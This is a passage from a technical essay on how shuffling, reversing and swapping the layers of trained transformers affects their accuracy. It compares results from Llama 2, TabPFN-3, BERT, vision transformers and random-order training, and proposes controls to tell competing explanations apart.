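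Reversal puts every correcting layer before the layer it corrects. Shuffling preserves about half of the corrections if a correcting layer still works several layers after the one it corrects. If it works only immediately afterward, a random order of 16 layers preserves about one of the 15 corrections on average, so shuffling has hardly any advantage over reversal.

As with paths, the chance that a chain of dependencies survives shuffling falls quickly with its length, and reversal breaks every chain. Dependence therefore favors shuffling most when layers need just one earlier result. If a task requires long chains, both arrangements should fail almost completely and score about the same. In models like Llama 3.1 70B, the difference in scores should also be larger for bands in the first half, where the layers build on each other more.

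### The size of updates

Later layers usually make larger updates. In all 16 models that Lad and colleagues measured, the output of the feed-forward networks grew with depth and peaked in the last few layers. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains why this would happen. Updates that point partly along the residual stream make it longer, so later layers need larger updates to have the same effect. In its experiments, the stream in standard models became up to 120 times as long as in a design that limits this growth.

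Normalization gives a layer's input the same length at the front of the band as at the back, so a late layer moved to the front can't adjust its update. It adds an update suited to a long residual stream to one that is still short.

A layer's weights also reflect its position. After normalizing a layer's input, a transformer multiplies each number in it by a learned weight. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) examined these weights in 16 trained language models from nine families and found that they grew with depth. In the feed-forward parts of Llama 2 7B, about 99% of them followed the same rising curve. The remaining 1% made the weight vector rotate gradually, by about 143 degrees from the first layer to the last. A layer keeps these weights when it moves, so a late layer amplifies its input by the same amount wherever it runs. Larger input weights don't guarantee a larger update,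 though, because the layer's other weights could compensate.

To see what reversal does, suppose the stream has length 10 when it enters a band of 16 layers. The first eight layers make updates of length 2 and the last eight make updates of length 4, all at right angles to one another and to the original stream.

| | Trained order | Shuffled (average) | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the first update relative to the stream | 20% | 30% | 40% |
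| Strength of the original contents after eight layers, once normalized | 87% | 75% | 66% |
| The same after all 16 layers | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The bottom row is the same throughout because the order of addition doesn't affect a sum, so large early updates can do harm only by changing what the other layers in the band receive. In this example, shuffling falls between the trained order and reversal, and the differences would disappear if all the updates had the same length.

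Measurements by Csordás and colleagues complicate this account. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of updates relative to the stream stayed fairly steady through the first half, became much smaller around the middle, and grew again only in the last few layers. The updates grew in absolute terms, but the stream grew faster. Late-middle updates are therefore weak in their usual place, and moving them to the front would make them stronger, but perhaps not unusually strong. The researchers suspect weight decay, a common training method that discourages large weights and so makes it harder for later layers to produce updates large enough to match the stream's growth. In the Qwen 3 models, later updates held their relative size better, so reversal might disturb those models more.

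The Jane Street puzzle provides the most thorough test of whether size reveals a layer's position, though its network isn't a transformer. Park put 48 blocks back in order. Each block expanded a list of 48 numbers to 96, set the negative ones to zero and reduced the list to 48 again before adding it to the stream. Using the 10,000 supplied inputs, he could score any order by its mean squared error against the original predictions, which is zero for the correct order.

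He first sorted the blocks from smallest to largest, using two different methods to measure size. One fed the raw input to each block and measured the average length of its update. The other used only the size of the block's output weights, so it needed no data. From either order, repeated rounds of swapping neighboring blocks restored the trained sequence exactly.

| Starting order | Error at the start | Error after the first round | Swaps needed in total |
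|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by update size | 0.037 | 0.022 (23 swaps) | 122 |
| Sorted by output weights | 0.076 | 0.006 (30 swaps) | 72 |
| Ranked from pairwise comparisons | 0.003 | 0.001 (21 swaps) | 37 |

A swap of neighbors changes the number of inversions by one, so sorting by update size gave an order with at most 122 inversions out of 1,128. Kendall's tau was therefore at least 0.78 for that order, and it was at least 0.87 for the order sorted by output weights. So size was a good guide to position in this network. Park measured every block on the same raw input, so the later blocks did not produce larger updates merely because they received a longer stream.

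The order that needed 72 swaps had twice the error of the one that needed 122, so the amount of rearrangement does not determine the damage. The first 30 swaps removed 92% of the error, which suggests that a few misplaced blocks caused most of it.

Park made the pairwise comparisons behind the third starting order by swapping blocks within the order sorted by update size. Of the 17,296 triples, 66 were contradictory. These came from 22 loops of three blocks each, all fewer than 15 places long, and involved weak preferences. If the preferences had been random, about a quarter of the triples would have formed loops.

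The method may have contributed to this result, which looks like strong evidence for a single direction through the network. The starting order was already close to correct, so most swaps would have increased the error and confirmed that order. Preferences that all agree with one order are automatically transitive. Repeating the comparisons from a random starting order would show how much of the consistency comes from the blocks themselves.

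The puzzle also doesn't show that size makes the order matter. Later blocks could be larger and also depend on earlier results, in which case sorting by size would work for a reason unrelated to the damage. But if size is the cause in transformers, reversal should do more damage than shuffling mainly in bands of layers where the updates grow quickly, and both should do nearly equal damage where the updates stay the same size.

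### Iterative refinement

The layers may divide the work very little. Under iterative refinement, each layer nudges the stream toward a better prediction, and later layers can compensate for earlier layers' errors. Csordás and colleagues found some support for this in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where the logit lens showed the prediction moving steadily toward its final form. They also trained linear maps to predict the stream in Qwen 2.5 14B from the stream in the much shallower 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread similar work over more, smaller steps.

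In the simplest version of refinement, order makes no difference. Suppose each layer moves the stream a fraction $\eta_i$ of the way toward the same target $t$:

$$x \;\to\; x + \eta_i(t - x)$$

Each layer multiplies the remaining distance by $1-\eta_i$, so the final distance is the product of these factors, which is the same in any order. Shuffling and reversal would both leave the model unchanged.

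A direction appears if the target shifts with depth. Suppose each of 16 layers moves the stream a tenth of the way toward its own target, with the targets at positions 1 to 16 along a line. Later steps partly undo earlier ones, so the last layer to run has about five times as much influence as the first. If the stream starts at 0, it ends at 8.7 in the trained order, at 5.2 under reversal, and at 6.9 on average under shuffling. Relative to the trained order's endpoint, the error is 3.5 for reversal and the root-mean-square error is 1.8 for shuffling.

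This ratio of 1.9 is close to the limit of 2 that follows from the commutator expansion, and it stays the same however little the targets shift. If the targets were a hundred times closer together, both errors would be a hundred times smaller. We would therefore learn little about how strongly directed the computation is from finding that reversal does nearly twice the damage of shuffling. We would need to know the absolute damage in both arrangements.

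Refinement explains gradual declines well, but it explains the effects of copying layers less well. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one was the most harmful treatment that Sun and colleagues tried, although a copy of one layer should be able to replace another if they all make much the same correction. Repeating that layer pushed the stream further and further from its usual contents instead of settling it on a prediction. When Lad and colleagues ran five consecutive layers twice each and kept all the others, the model's predictions became more confident if the repeated layers were in its second half. Repeating layers near 80% to 90% of the depth also improved some benchmark scores. Refinement may therefore describe the later layers better than the whole middle.

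Even there, progress need not be steady. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) compared the answers that models favored at different depths. Between 25% and 90% of the way through, the models temporarily favored the wrong answer, which late layers then corrected. Deng confirmed the effect by transplanting activations in 17 models. If those late layers ran before the mistake appeared, they might have nothing to correct.

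A strict sequence of steps is the opposite extreme from refinement. A model might answer "In which country was the author of this book born?" by identifying the author in one group of layers and the country in a later group. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with questions that require chaining two to four facts. They copied the stream at various layers of GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what the copied vector represents. They then recorded the earliest layer at which they could decode each intermediate answer and the final answer from these descriptions.

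For four-fact questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question. The first intermediate answer appeared at layer 5.6, at the token that names the subject. This departure from the expected order became more common as the questions got longer.

| Facts needed | Questions compared | Final answer decodable before the first intermediate one |
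|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 116 | 70% |

The averages for two-fact questions were in the expected order, which may be why earlier studies of such questions found a neat sequence of steps. GPT-J is a less clear case, because its average for the final answer to four-fact questions was layer 9.5, compared with layer 5.4 for the first intermediate answer.

The model may not use an answer that can be decoded from the stream. Some final answers may be easy to guess from the wording of the question, and descriptions taken from early layers are noisy and often mention common places by chance. The reversal in Llama 3 remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out unreliable descriptions. They also disturbed the stream at different tokens to see which ones affected the answer. Disturbing early layers at the last tokens strongly affected the answer in GPT-J, but in Llama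 3 it had much less effect than disturbing the subject token. The early answers that most clearly contradict the strict sequence may therefore contribute little to Llama 3's final answer.

Their explanation still gives depth a broad direction. Early feed-forward networks recall many related facts at once, including possible final answers, and attention in deeper layers selects among them. The facts can be recalled in any order, but recall has to come before selection. If so, rearranging the early-middle layers among themselves should do little damage, while putting the selecting layers first should do a lot. This prediction is close to that of the stages account, and much weaker than requiring a fixed order for every step.

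### Controls that would tell the accounts apart

All four accounts can explain why shuffling beat reversal in Llama 2, so telling them apart requires changing one possible cause while holding the others fixed.

Update size is the easiest factor to isolate. After reversing the layers, an experimenter could rescale each update to the normal length for its new position, so that the residual stream grows as it did in training. But rescaling alone would also weaken the late layers' contribution to the output, which could itself do harm. To prevent this, the experimenter could keep two running totals, one with rescaled updates for the layers in the band to read, and one with updates of their original length for the layers after the band. If reversal then did no worse than shuffling with the same correction, update size would be the likely cause of the original difference.

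The opposite test keeps the layers in their trained order but gives each update in the first total the size it would have had under reversal. Any damage would then come from the change in size alone.

Testing for dependence requires a different control. Before reordering any layers, the experimenter could use the direct-effect test from Csordás and colleagues to identify the most strongly linked pairs. The experimenter could then draw many random orders with the same number of inversions and compare those that keep the linked pairs in their trained order with those that invert them. A nearly complete reversal that keeps only the linked pairs in their trained order would be even more informative. If it recovered most of the lost performance, a few specific dependencies would matter more than the general direction of the middle layers.

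To test for stages, it should be enough to move a band of fixed width through the model and compare shuffling it with reversing it at each position. Kapl and colleagues already vary the depth of their block swaps in a similar way, but they don't compare shuffling with reversal.

If the refinement account is right, nearly every layer should improve the prediction, whatever the order. An experimenter could test this by stopping the reversed band after one layer, then after two, and so on, each time passing the stream straight to the untouched late layers. The table shows the results each account predicts.

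| Account | Where reversal should do worse than shuffling | After correcting update sizes | As more of the reversed band runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | In bands that cross a stage boundary | Difference remains | Little improvement until the early-middle layers run |
| Dependence | In bands with strongly linked pairs | Difference remains | Some layers add little or do harm |
| Size | In bands where updates grow quickly | Difference disappears | Large disturbance from the first few layers |
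| Refinement | Nowhere, or slightly everywhere | Little change | Steady improvement |

The results in a real model would probably be mixed. For example, correcting the sizes might remove part of the difference between reversal and shuffling, with the rest appearing only in bands that cross the midpoint. Each control should include the shuffled model as well as the reversed one, because a correction that helps both equally would improve the scores without explaining why reversal does worse.

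## Models in which order matters less or reversal is no worse

Reversing the layers of TabPFN-3 did slightly less damage than shuffling them, the opposite of the result in Llama 2 and BERT. TabPFN-3 is a transformer that takes in a table where some rows have labels, such as whether a customer left a bank, and predicts the labels of the other rows in one pass. Six preliminary blocks turn each row into a vector. The next 24 layers pass information between rows, and a final step predicts each missing label by comparing that row's vector with those of the labeled rows. Gong and colleagues rearranged the 24 layers of the frozen model and tested it on 60 datasets.

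| Order of the 24 layers | Mean accuracy | Compression ratio | Datasets on which the trained order was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80.6% | 1.935 | |
| Shuffled | 65.0% | 1.053 | 58 of 60 |
| Reversed | 68.2% | 1.012 | 56 of 60 |

The compression ratio is based on how widely the row vectors spread out. After each layer, Gong and colleagues counted the independent directions that account for 90% of the variation among the vectors. In the trained order, this count rises early, stays high and drops near the end. The ratio is the highest count divided by the final one, so it can't be less than 1. Because both rearrangements pushed it almost to 1, the small difference between them means little. The reversed model also had the lower ratio and the higher accuracy, so loss of compression can't explain why it did better than the shuffled one.

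### How firm the difference is

The paper describes the two conditions as "a shuffled ordering" and "complete reversal of the learned sequence", so the reversal included the first and last of the 24 layers. The paper doesn't report how many random orders the shuffled score is based on. If it was only one, the result is weak evidence about shuffling in general, because a reversed model only as good as a typical shuffled one would still beat a single random order half the time. Testing on more datasets doesn't fix this if every dataset uses the same order.

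Gong and colleagues compared each condition with the trained order using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired scores, but they didn't test shuffling against reversal. If the difference between shuffling and reversal typically varied by 12 points from one dataset to the next, the 3.2-point gap would be about two standard errors from zero. With more variation, chance could easily account for the gap.

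The paper's p-values also look more like those of 30 datasets than of 60. It reports $8.65 \times 10^{-7}$ for a comparison that the trained order won 60 times out of 60. When every difference favors the same side, the usual approximation for this test gives about $9 \times 10^{-7}$ for 30 datasets and $8 \times 10^{-12}$ for 60. The trained order is clearly better either way, but the comparison of shuffling with reversal may rest on less data than it seems.

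The accuracies are also not normalized. On a table where 70% of the rows have the same label, a model that always predicts that label scores 70%. Accuracies of 65% and 68% could therefore belong to two models that still work fairly well or to two that do little better than guessing. In the second case, the difference between them would mean little. It's safest to conclude only that reversal was no worse than shuffling in this experiment.

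### Possible reasons for the difference from Llama 2

Even a tie between reversal and shuffling would need explaining, and part of the explanation may be the range of layers moved. Sun and colleagues mostly left the ends of Llama 2 in place, whereas Gong and colleagues moved every layer. Reversing all 24 layers swaps the first and last layers but keeps the middle ones near the middle, so the tenth to eighteenth layers run in the seventh to fifteenth positions. These are roughly the layers that change the row vectors least, and the largest changes come at the two ends. Reversal therefore keeps the large changes at the ends and the small ones in the middle, while shuffling mixes them.

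Results from BERT give some support to the idea that layers from opposite ends can replace each other. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* reports swapping every pair of the 12 layers in BERT-base. Accuracy generally fell as the swapped layers got farther apart, but it rose again at distances above nine. The model scored 80% when intact, 70% with the first and last layers swapped, and 62% with the first and eleventh swapped. In TabPFN-3, however, the early layers spread the vectors out and the late ones compress them, so both groups may make large changes without being interchangeable.

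The closest match in Llama 2 would be the widest bands that Sun and colleagues tested, with 29 or 31 of the 32 layers. Comparing TabPFN-3 with the shuffling and reversal results at those widths would be fairer than comparing it with the narrower bands. Rearranging only the middle layers of TabPFN-3 would also be easy. If shuffling then did better than reversal, moving the end layers would probably explain the present result.

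Models for tabular data may also depend differently on layer order. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in six such models, including three earlier versions of TabPFN. Skipping a middle or late layer usually did little harm, but the models were considerably more sensitive to swaps than language models are. The researchers suggest that some layers have adapted closely to one another, but also note that a swap disturbs two layers and a skip only one. The team's earlier study, *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025), found that swapping layers in the middle of TabPFN's second version caused a significant loss.

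Sensitivity to swaps doesn't determine whether shuffling or reversal should do more damage. Reversal should do less damage than shuffling if each layer mainly needs to follow one it was next to in training, but more if the layers mainly need to run in their trained order.

In TabPFN-3, running the later layers out of order may be worse than not running them. When Gong and colleagues took the model's prediction after the third of its 24 layers, accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 87.4% after the last. Stopping early therefore reduced accuracy by 7 points, while reversal reduced it by 12.4 and shuffling by 15.6. This comparison is rough because the datasets were not the same, but it suggests a difference from Llama 2, where running the middle layers in reverse worked better than skipping them.

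Displaced early layers could account for much of the loss of accuracy. The model that stops early still has its first three layers in place, but the rearranged models don't, and Balef and colleagues found that skipping an early layer did the most damage in their models. An experimenter could check by keeping the first three layers in place and reversing the other 21. If accuracy stayed below that of the model with only three layers, the out-of-order updates would be doing harm.

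There isn't enough evidence to prefer any of these explanations. The error from reversal can also be smaller simply because the commutators partly cancel, which can happen without any special feature of tables. Language models also differ from one another, and Pythia tolerates reordering less well than some others.

### Two studies of shuffled BERT

A trained model's dependence on layer order could come from the design of transformers or from training with the layers in one fixed order. Two early studies of BERT seem to disagree about how strong this dependence is. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled all 12 layers of BERT-base after its general training on text, then trained the whole model separately on three tasks, with 5,000 examples for each. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, whether a sentence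 answers a question, and whether a sentence is grammatical.

On average, the shuffled models were not much better than models whose layers started from random weights. BERT's layers were therefore of little use out of their original order. If pretraining had only given each layer good starting weights, those weights should have helped in any position.

Tamkin and colleagues used the same ten random orders for all three tasks. Orders that worked badly for one task tended to work badly for the others, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83. This suggests that some of the damage comes from relations between layers that BERT learned before it saw any of the tasks, though it's unclear which ones. Some of the ten orders were probably closer to the trained order than others, and those may have done better on all three tasks. Plotting accuracy against each order's Kendall's tau with the trained order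 would show whether the amount of disorder explains the pattern or whether particular pairs of layers matter. Ten orders is also a small sample, and the ordinary correlation between scores on the film and question tasks was only 0.46, which could be chance.

*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* concludes that the layers are "highly commutative". The researchers took a BERT-base trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers. For each number $k$ of layers left in place, they tested 100 shuffles without further training. The median accuracy fell to the level of guessing only when three or fewer layers stayed in place, and at every value of $k$ many of the shuffled models scored well above guessing.

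After three more training passes through about 39,000 examples, some shuffled models with five or more layers still in place matched or beat the original. Models with fewer fixed layers still recovered much of their accuracy. This training took fewer than 2,000 weight updates, compared with more than a million in BERT's general training.

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Keeping some layers in place greatly reduces the disorder. If $k$ of $n$ layers stay fixed and the other $m = n-k$ are shuffled, the definitions give an average of

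$$\frac{m(m-1)}{4} + \frac{k(m-1)}{3}$$

inversions. For BERT's 12 layers, the average tau is 0.38 with five fixed layers, 0.21 with three, and 0 with none. Tamkin and colleagues tested only the last case. In the other study, the typical model was already guessing by the time the fixed layers were down to three. Both studies therefore found that BERT loses almost everything when nearly all of its layers move.

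The studies also summarize their results differently. The models that matched the original used the best of 100 orders, whereas Tamkin and colleagues emphasize the average of ten. A few of 100 orders can perform well even if the average is poor.

The remaining disagreement is about training after the shuffle. The models that recovered had learned their task before their layers were moved, and they then saw about eight times as many examples as Tamkin and colleagues' models did. The researchers suggest that the models might have recovered quickly because their layers are similar enough to take over each other's roles. But they didn't compare the shuffled models with models that had random weights in the same layers, so we can't tell how much of the recovery was ordinary relearning. Tamkin and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, and found that the original weights of the middle and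 later layers often mattered less when the model had more training examples, apparently because it could learn substitutes for them.

The recovery shows that a network can switch fairly quickly from depending on one layer order to depending on another, which would be surprising if its design dictated the order.

### Training with a random order

*LayerShuffle* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues) shows how well a model can learn to work with its layers in any order. Its method shuffles the layers anew for every batch of training images. The researchers used it to further train two 12-layer vision transformers with published weights, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, for up to 20 passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They did the same with CIFAR-100, a smaller collection, for up to 100 passes. For comparison, they gave other copies of the models some further training with the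 layers in the usual order. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each figure averaged over five models.

| Model and images | Usual training, trained order | Usual training, random order | Random-order training, original order | Random-order training, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.6 | 0.1 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.2 | 0.1 | 76.6 | 66.6 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 89.6 | 0.6 | 64.4 | 54.3 |
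| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 0.5 | 75.0 | 65.0 |

Guessing scores 0.1% on ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the ordinary models did no better than chance when shuffled. This agrees with the studies of BERT but contrasts with the gradual decline in Llama 2, where the first and last layers usually stayed in place. Shuffling only the middle layers of the vision transformers would show how much of their lost accuracy comes from those layers.

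Random-order training raised accuracy with the layers in a random order from nothing to between 54% and 67%. Twelve layers have 479 million possible orders, and the ImageNet training could cover about 200,000 at most. Nearly every order in the tests was therefore new to the model, so the layers must have learned something general about working in different positions.

On ImageNet, the retrained models scored 5 to 7 points below the ordinary models when run in their original order and 15 to 20 points below them when run in a random order. On CIFAR-100, the two gaps were 12 to 25 points and 22 to 35 points. The retrained models still did 10 to 12 points better in their original order than in a random one. The researchers attribute this to the earlier training in that order, whose effects the retraining hadn't fully removed.

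The researchers measured how much each layer added to the vector that the model uses to classify the image. In the retrained models, many layers added more when they ran near their original position and less when they ran far from it. In the ordinary models, a layer's contribution didn't depend on its position in this way. This difference seems to partly explain why the retrained models tolerate a changed order, because a layer that adds little passes the residual stream on almost unchanged and the next layer can still use it.

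A layer needs some information about its position to make smaller updates in unfamiliar positions. In one version, the researchers gave each layer an extra input that encoded its current position. This improved accuracy with the layers in random order by about 1 point in ViT-B/16 and slightly reduced it in DeiT-B on both sets of images. In another version, they trained a small network to identify a layer's position from its output, and it was right 99.99% of the time. The residual stream evidently already contains enough information about depth.

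A model that tolerates missing layers may still depend on their order. The researchers also trained ViT-B/16 with LayerDrop, which skips randomly chosen layers during training but keeps the rest in order. The resulting models kept most of their accuracy when a few layers were missing but failed when the layers ran in a random order.

The study didn't include reversal, and no reversal test appears to have been published for any vision, speech or diffusion transformer. The LayerShuffle models would be interesting to test first. If their layers contribute less the farther they are from their original positions, reversal should do more damage than a typical shuffle, because it moves each of the 12 layers by an average of 6 places instead of 4. If the models are equally robust to all new orders, they should score about the same under reversal as under any other order.

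### Training from scratch without a fixed order

LayerShuffle began with models whose layers already had established roles, whereas Mohamud and Ravanelli (2026), in *Random Recursive Models*, trained small models from scratch with no fixed layer order. At each step, in both training and use, the model applies one layer chosen at random from a pool of two or four. A layer may run several times or not at all, so this is not strictly shuffling, but no layer can rely on a particular predecessor.

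These models lost little or no accuracy when their layers ran in random order. A conventional eight-layer transformer solved 85.8% of Sudoku puzzles, while a model that took 16 random steps through a pool of four layers solved 86.0%, and one with a pool of two solved 84.5%. On another type of logic puzzle, two layers in random order scored 95.5%, compared with 95.0% for eight layers in a fixed order. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 image classification dropped by about 1 point, but averaging 16 random runs for each image made up the difference.

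The Tiny Recursive Model solves hard puzzles by applying two layers many times in a set sequence. When Mohamud and Ravanelli changed only the order, choosing between the two layers at random, accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles rose from 87.6% to 89.2%. The small variation they report comes from repeated tests of one trained model, so part of the improvement could be due to chance in training.

Layers trained without a fixed order can therefore work well without one, at least when there are few of them and the tasks are small. The tasks may also favor this design. A single layer applied repeatedly already did well on CIFAR-10 and the difficult Sudoku puzzles, which suggests that both tasks suit repeated refinement. Nobody seems to have trained a large language model this way, and such a model might need more specialized layers than a pool of interchangeable ones can provide.

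Balef and colleagues obtained a similar result for tables. They trained a small TabPFN-style model with six layers and another with a single layer that runs six times. The second performed almost as well as the first with a fifth as many parameters. A single repeated layer has no order to change, so making predictions from tables doesn't in itself require different layers in a particular order. TabPFN-3 probably depends on order because it learned 24 different layers in fixed positions. However, the small models were much less accurate than the best larger ones, and some of the larger models' extra accuracy may require distinct layers. The depth-grown models are further evidence that training affects how a model depends on order, since the way their layers were added changed which kinds of reordering they could tolerate.

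### Changing the arrangement before training

In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers*, Press, Smith and Levy (2019) looked for an effect of order that is present before the layers are trained and so can't be due to training. A standard 16-layer transformer alternates 16 attention parts with 16 feed-forward parts, one of each per layer. They separated the two parts of each layer, put the 32 parts in random order, and trained the resulting language model from scratch on text from Wikipedia. They did this for 20 different arrangements.

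Before training, all the attention parts share a design and start with random weights, as do all the feed-forward parts, so swapping two parts of the same kind makes no systematic difference. The experiment therefore tests only whether the pattern of attention and feed-forward parts matters, not whether trained layers can be swapped.

The pattern mattered fairly little. Five standard models with different random starting weights averaged a perplexity of 18.65, while the 20 rearranged models averaged 19.23, about 3% higher. The rearranged models ranged from 18.19 to 20.74, and seven of them matched or beat the standard average. Calvo González and colleagues found that shuffling eleven layers of Llama 2 7B after training raised perplexity by almost half. The models and texts were different, but the contrast fits the idea that most of the dependence on order develops during training.

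The design does seem to mildly favor some orders, as the more successful arrangements tended to have more attention sublayers in the first half and more feed-forward sublayers in the second. Press and colleagues used this to design a "sandwich" transformer, which starts with several attention sublayers, alternates in the middle, and ends with the same number of feed-forward sublayers. With six at each end, average perplexity over five training runs fell to 17.98. On a collection of books, a version with seven at each end reached 10.83, versus 11.89 for the standard design.

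The preference is modest and depends on the task. Putting all 16 attention parts before all 16 feed-forward parts gave a perplexity of 18.82, about the same as the standard model. The sandwich design barely helped models that predict text one character at a time, and it had no significant effect on machine translation.
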